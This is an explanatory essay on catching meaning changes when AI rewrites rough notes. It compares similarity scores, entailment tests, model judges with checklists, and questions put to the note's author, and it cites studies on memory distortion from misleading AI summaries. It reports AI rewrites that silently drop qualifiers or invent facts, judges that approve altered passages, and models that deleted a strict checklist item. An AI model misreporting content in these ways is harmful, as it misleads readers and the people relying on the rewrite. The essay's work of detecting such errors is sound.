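Comparing a rewrite with the notes can catch a dropped condition or an invented deadline, but somebody has to check with the colleague to catch a mistake in the notes, such as "Q3" typed for "Q2". The most common automatic comparisons also miss small changes that reverse or strengthen a claim, although a short checklist can make one of these comparisons much more reliable.

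Two invented changes are useful for comparing the methods. One changes "the numbers are not final" to "the numbers are final", and the other changes "the client often pays late" to "the client always pays late".

### Similarity scores

The check that takes the least compute turns both texts into embeddings and accepts the rewrite if their similarity is above a fixed threshold. Laban and colleagues found that general similarity measures miss many fine changes in documents. Frias (2026) later showed, in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, how badly this check can fail in a working product.

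Frias audited a program that checked whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same as the original. The program was meant to flag any rewrite whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites with altered meanings, and it flagged none of them. In one, an instruction to "withhold" a study drug from anyone with chest tightness became one to "administer" it, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96.

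A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. The altered rewrites scored between 0.83 and almost 1, while 15 faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99. In one of the two sets of examples, every edit that weakened "must" to "should" scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

The scores depend heavily on wording, and a reversal usually changes fewer words than a good paraphrase does. A simple way to see this is to divide the number of words two sentences share by the number of different words they contain between them:

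| Original | New version | Word overlap | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers are not final | The numbers are final | 4/5 = 0.80 | No |
| The numbers are not final | The figures could still change | 1/9 = 0.11 | Yes |
| The client often pays late | The client always pays late | 4/6 = 0.67 | No |
| The client often pays late | They frequently miss our payment deadlines | 0/11 = 0 | Yes |

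In Frias's examples, this overlap averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for complete, faithful restatements. Embeddings do more than count shared words, but the similarity scores tended to rise and fall with the overlap. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a sentence saying that funding "may be available" has a similarity of 0.96 to one saying that it "may very well be available". Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

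*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. This definition works for a search engine, because someone looking for pages about late payments probably wants to see both sentences about the client.

When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equal word overlap, the best two embedding models could usually distinguish them. But putting one of those models into the audited program didn't fix the program. All the test sets were small.

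Rough notes make the problem worse, because a good rewrite changes almost every word. "Nums prob ok" shares no words with "The numbers are probably fine". A low score is therefore weak evidence of an error, and a rewrite with a high score still needs to be read.

### Entailment and question-answering tests

An entailment test uses a model to decide whether one text follows from another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be true too. The answer depends on which text comes first:

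| Change | Does the rewrite follow from the note? | Does the note follow from the rewrite? |
|---|---|---|
| "not final" becomes "final" | No | No |
| "often" becomes "always" | No | Yes |
| "always" becomes "often" | Yes | No |
| "probably OK, not final" becomes "probably OK" | Yes | No |

A test that checks only whether the note follows from the rewrite would accept the change from "often" to "always", because a client who always pays late also often pays late. A test that checks only whether the rewrite follows from the note would miss the omission in the last row. Many checks deliberately run in one direction. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, instructs a checker to look only for invented content and not to penalise omissions. This makes sense for novels, because a summary has to leave out nearly everything, but the same instructions would approve a summary of the colleague's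 note that omitted "not final".

Running the test in both directions catches all four changes in principle, but it also rejects every guess, including the correct ones, because "I can do Friday" doesn't follow from "can do fri". For rough notes, the failures are most useful as a list of things to look up or ask about.

Entailment models also make mistakes. Frias tried one in place of the similarity score. It ranked a faithful rewrite above an altered one about 83% of the time on one set of examples, but only 53% of the time on a second set, written separately, which is barely better than chance. The second set had only 40 examples, so the true figure could be quite a bit higher or lower.

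In a question-answering test, a model writes questions about the note or the rewrite and answers them from both, and a program compares the answers. "Are the numbers final?" gets "no" from the note and "yes" from the rewrite, which reveals the missing "not". "How often does the client pay late?" reveals the other change, but "Does the client pay late?" gets "yes" both times. The test can find only the differences that its questions cover, so a thorough test needs questions written from the note to find what the rewrite left out, and questions written from the rewrite to find what it added.

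The program also has to decide whether two answers match. If it uses a similarity score, it may well treat "often" and "always" as the same answer.

Automatic measures can also react to harmless changes. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used a model to rewrite summaries without changing their meaning, using synonyms, simpler sentences or logically equivalent negations. Kaliutau cites the paper as showing that such edits can still shift the scores.

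### Model judges

A *model judge* is a language model used to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. It is more flexible than the other checks because it can read a whole passage, follow instructions and explain its verdict. In November 2026, Kaliutau tested whether these judges detect a change in what a text commits its writer to.

Kaliutau took 80 passages of 47 to 262 words, each on a different topic, and planted one change in each. Forty of the changes affected how possible or necessary something was, 29 affected how often or how widely it held, and 11 affected precision.

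Four models judged each change in two settings. In the first, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the second, Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open models, reworded the other sentences but left the altered sentence exactly as it was. The judges then saw the reworded passages again with a short checklist in their instructions. They should have rejected the altered passage every time. The table shows how often they approved it.

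| Judge | Planted change only | Other sentences reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

The totals vary because some responses were incomplete or in the wrong format. Among passages with a usable verdict in both settings, rewording the other sentences raised the false approval rate by 23 percentage points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 60 for DeepSeek. The checklist then lowered it by 24 points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 55 for Gemma and 76 for DeepSeek.

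The middle column is the most relevant to a colleague's notes, because a model that turns notes into prose rewords everything. A judge that catches nearly every change in a lightly edited text may miss a third of the changes in a full rewrite.

One passage changed "often" to "always" in a sentence about mistaking familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected the passage when that was the only change. When the passage was also reworded, DeepSeek approved it and described the difference as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded text. Here the judge detected the change but applied too loose a standard, which better instructions can fix.

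Other judges may have failed to detect the change in wording. Qwen's explanations contained both the old and the new wording in 13 of its 27 false approvals, while Gemma's did so in none of its 61. These counts come from a word search, so they are only a rough guide to what the models detected.

The checklist told the judges to check seven things. The examples here are invented:

| What to check | A change the judge should reject |
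|---|---|
| Factual claims | "Sam has the contract" becomes "Priya has the contract" |
| Qualifications | "fine for UK orders" becomes "fine" |
| Negation | "not final" becomes "final" |
| Possibility and necessity | "may need a new contract" becomes "needs a new contract" |
| Frequency | "often pays late" becomes "always pays late" |
| Scope | "some invoices are wrong" becomes "the invoices are wrong" |
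| Cause | "sales fell after the price rise" becomes "sales fell because of the price rise" |

It also told them to reject a text with added or missing claims or a different degree of certainty, even if the topic and general message matched. They had to name the exact commitment that had changed.

These results are a good reason to use a checklist, but they come from a small and rather artificial test. Kaliutau planted changes that were meant to be clear, so the percentages don't show how often judges fail in ordinary use. One model did all the rewording, and each judge gave one response per case. The judges were fairly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

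A review of 24 reworded passages found a possible change besides the planted one in 20 of them. A judge using the checklist could therefore have rejected a passage for a reason unrelated to the planted change, and the rejection would still have counted in the checklist's favor.

### False alarms

Kaliutau's study didn't measure how often the checklist makes a judge reject a sound paraphrase, and this is its most important gap. Each judge also saw a version of the passage with only the heading changed, and the judges accepted 909 of 924 of these. But GLM accepted only 69 of 77 when it used the checklist, and a paraphrase differs from its source by much more than a heading.

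*Rubrics Carry the Standard* measured false alarms with different checklists. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged two sets of texts that people had already labelled sound or faulty. One set contained summaries of chats and meetings, and the other news summaries and answers to questions. A text passed only if it met every item on the checklist.

| Checklist | Chats and meetings: sound texts passed | Chats and meetings: faulty texts caught | Answers and news: sound texts passed | Answers and news: faulty texts caught |
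|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 items | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 items | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 items | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

If 20 out of 100 meeting summaries are faulty, using a ten-item checklist instead of none would catch one or two more of the faulty ones and wrongly reject about 12 more of the good ones.

Small error rates add up when a text has to pass every item. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of sound texts, and these errors are independent, about 40% of sound texts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) fail at least one item. On the answers and news summaries, the judge wrongly failed 25% of sound texts when it read the same ten items as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict. Kaliutau's judges also gave one overall verdict, so their false-alarm rate may be closer to 25% than to the ten-item figure, though their instruction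 to reject any added claim is strict.

For a single note, a false alarm only makes somebody reread a sentence, which is worth it to catch a dropped "not". False alarms matter more if a program automatically rewrites whatever the judge rejects, because each rewrite could change the meaning.

It's also unwise to have a model keep revising the checklist. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* describes a separate test on security reports in which models deleted an item that required a report to cover every real weakness, treating it as vague. The judge had caught every report with an unexpected omission, but after the revisions it caught between 8% and 25% of them.

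### A full check of the example note

A person can check a short note by hand in a few minutes. The note was:

> Spoke w Dana re Q3. nums prob ok not final. hold off on client til legal back? can do fri

Suppose a model turned it into this:

> Dana confirmed the Q3 numbers. We will wait for Legal to respond before contacting the client, and can finalise on Friday.

The checker first goes through the note to see whether each of its commitments appears in the rewrite, then goes through the rewrite to find anything the note doesn't support.

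| Note | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The writer spoke with Dana | No mention of the writer speaking with her | Dropped |
| The subject was Q3 | "the Q3 numbers" | Kept |
| The numbers are probably OK | "confirmed" | Changed: the doubt has gone |
| The numbers aren't final | Nothing | Dropped |
| The thing to delay involves the client | "before contacting the client" | Kept |
| The delay would last until "legal back" | "for Legal to respond" | Changed: two readings have become one |
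| Whether to hold off is an open question | "We will wait" | Changed: the question is now a decision |
| Somebody can do something on Friday | "can finalise on Friday" | Kept |
| Doesn't show whose opinion "prob ok" is | Dana's | Invented |
| Doesn't name the action to delay | "contacting" | Invented |
| Doesn't show who is free on Friday, or for what | "We" can "finalise" | Invented |
| Doesn't give a date for "legal back" | Suggests that Legal will respond by Friday | Invented |

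The rewrite keeps only three of the note's eight commitments intact: the quarter, the client and the day. Someone skimming it would probably look for those details. The most serious error is that the rewrite calls the numbers "confirmed" and omits "not final", which gives a reader good reason to send the client figures that may still change.

The user can repair most of what the model dropped or changed by going back to the note and restoring the conversation, "probably", "not final", the question and the ambiguous "until Legal is back". To check what the model invented, the user has to ask the colleague or Dana. Some of the inventions may be right, since Dana may well have been the one who thought the numbers were OK, but the user can't tell from the note.

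A model can produce a first draft of such a table. Instructions for it could combine Kaliutau's checklist with a check in both directions:

> List every point in these notes. For each one, include who said or thought it, how certain it is, how often or how widely it holds, any number, date or condition, and whether it is a question. Next to each point, quote any matching words from the rewrite and mark the point as kept, changed or dropped. Then list everything in the rewrite that the notes don't support. Include differences that seem minor.

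No published study has tested this wording. The last sentence is there because of DeepSeek's verdict on "often" and "always". Asking for quotations makes the table quicker to check, because a person can see at once whether the quoted words match.

### Asking the author before showing the rewrite

Asking the colleague whether the rewrite is right may not be a reliable check, because reading it may affect what they remember.

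Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how misleading AI summaries affect people's memory of an event. Participants watched a 25-second animation in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the video that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then took a memory test about the video itself.

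The researchers analysed answers from 328 of the 331 people who finished. People who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign 83.6% of the time. Those who had read a misleading one chose it 44.8% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. They hadn't simply forgotten the video, since participants were 96.6% accurate on whether the scene took place during the day or at night, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

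Telling participants that an AI, rather than a professional transcriber, had written the summary didn't help them. According to Khusainov's Russian article *Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* (2026), 46.3% of those who read a misleading summary labelled as AI-written chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% when it was labelled as a transcriber's. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) adds that people's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either.

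The researchers put the wrong sign in the summaries on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often models' own mistakes distort memory. They studied those mistakes separately by having ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise both videos five times. Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The sample is tiny, and describing a video is a different task from rewriting notes.

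These results give some support to asking a colleague what they meant before showing them the rewrite. This inference could be wrong, because the study was about witnessed events. Participants had to remember a small detail of a cartoon they had watched once, whereas a colleague can look at their own note and probably cared about what they wrote. The researchers also didn't test whether writing down their memories first protects people better.

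Even so, a colleague who left a note two weeks ago may have only a vague memory of the call. If the rewrite says that Dana confirmed the numbers, they may see "prob ok" in their note and still not remember that it was their own impression. When the rewrite comes with a request for confirmation, they also read it just before they have to remember the call, which is when a mistake in it could mislead them more. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 study in which Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information had a larger effect just before a memory test than immediately after the event.

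Even apart from the memory research, it helps to ask the colleague before showing them the rewrite, because their answer is then independent of it and the user can compare the two. If the colleague sees the rewrite first and approves it, it could be right, or they could have skimmed it and thought it sounded fine. The essay experiment showed that people can be satisfied with text that doesn't sound like them.

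A colleague who is sceptical of AI may still be swayed by the rewrite. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they preferred the reviews. But the summaries influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they reported.

The wording of a question can also change the colleague's answer. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes an experiment in which misleading suggestions in a chatbot's questions altered people's testimony about an armed robbery they had watched on video. "Did Dana confirm the numbers?" contains a similar suggestion, which "What did Dana say about the numbers?" avoids. The question can still offer possible answers to save the colleague time, as long as it gives them equal weight and leaves room for another.

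For the note about Dana, the first message could be:

> I'm writing up your note about Dana and Q3. What did you want to happen with the client, and when? Who thinks the numbers are OK? Does "legal back" mean a reply from the legal department, the lawyer's return from leave, or something else? Who can do what on Friday?

The user can use the answers to correct the rewrite, then show it to the colleague with each changed or added point next to the original words. The colleague can check this more easily than a finished paragraph.

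Writers are poor judges of their own clarity, so even a careful colleague may see nothing wrong with "until Legal is back". To find out whether a reader has understood the text, the colleague needs to hear what the reader plans to do, for example "I won't send the client anything until the lawyer is back on the 14th." The colleague can then spot a misunderstanding they would have missed when rereading their own words.

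Finally, it helps to keep the original note and the colleague's answers with the rewrite. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found that people misremember which texts and ideas they created with AI. A few months later, the colleague may believe that "Dana confirmed" was their own phrase.

If there is time for only one of the two messages, it should usually be the questions, because the answers can correct an error the user hasn't noticed.

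### Testing a tool on many notes

An office that plans to use the same tool for hundreds of notes can test it first. The standard should be what the authors say they meant. Each author writes a note as usual and, on the same day and before seeing any rewrite, lists the points they wanted a reader to understand. Someone who doesn't know which tool produced the rewrite then compares it with the list, and the author settles any doubtful cases.

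Giving a few colleagues the same notes is a useful check. If they also misread "can do fri", the notes probably didn't contain the information, and a better tool won't help. The count should also separate wrong guesses that the tool marked as guesses from those it stated as fact, since only the second kind are silent substitutions.

If the tool includes an automatic check, the office should plant errors to test it. In *InFi-Check* (2026), a model turns a prediction into a statement that the event has already happened, then puts the false statement into a summary. Frias recommends testing with pairs of texts that have similar wording but different meanings, and with pairs that are paraphrases of each other. None of the four software test suites Frias examined included a pair with similar wording and opposite meanings.

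People who didn't build the tool should write some of the test notes. One of Frias's attempted repairs scored 0.75 on the project's own test examples but 0.53 on examples written separately, where 0.5 is chance.

The results should give both the share of sound rewrites that the check accepts and the share of faulty ones that it catches, because a useless check can still have high accuracy when most rewrites are faulty. One checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* accepted only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed.

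A perfect score on a small test is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the tool makes a serious error in a proportion p of notes, and the errors are independent. The chance of seeing none in n notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 60 notes without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%. If one of the 60 had a serious error, that upper bound would be nearly 8%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 notes without a serious error.

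The same rule applies to the experiments in this section. GLM approved none of 77 altered passages when it had the checklist, but its true rate of false approval could still be almost 4%.

The calculation should count notes rather than commitments, because a model that misunderstands what a note is about may get most of the note wrong at once. Sixty notes with eight commitments each therefore count as sixty tests, not 480. The bound holds only for notes similar to those in the test. Sixty error-free results from one tidy writer reveal little about how the tool will handle notes that a colleague types on a phone between meetings, and a new version of the model needs a new test.
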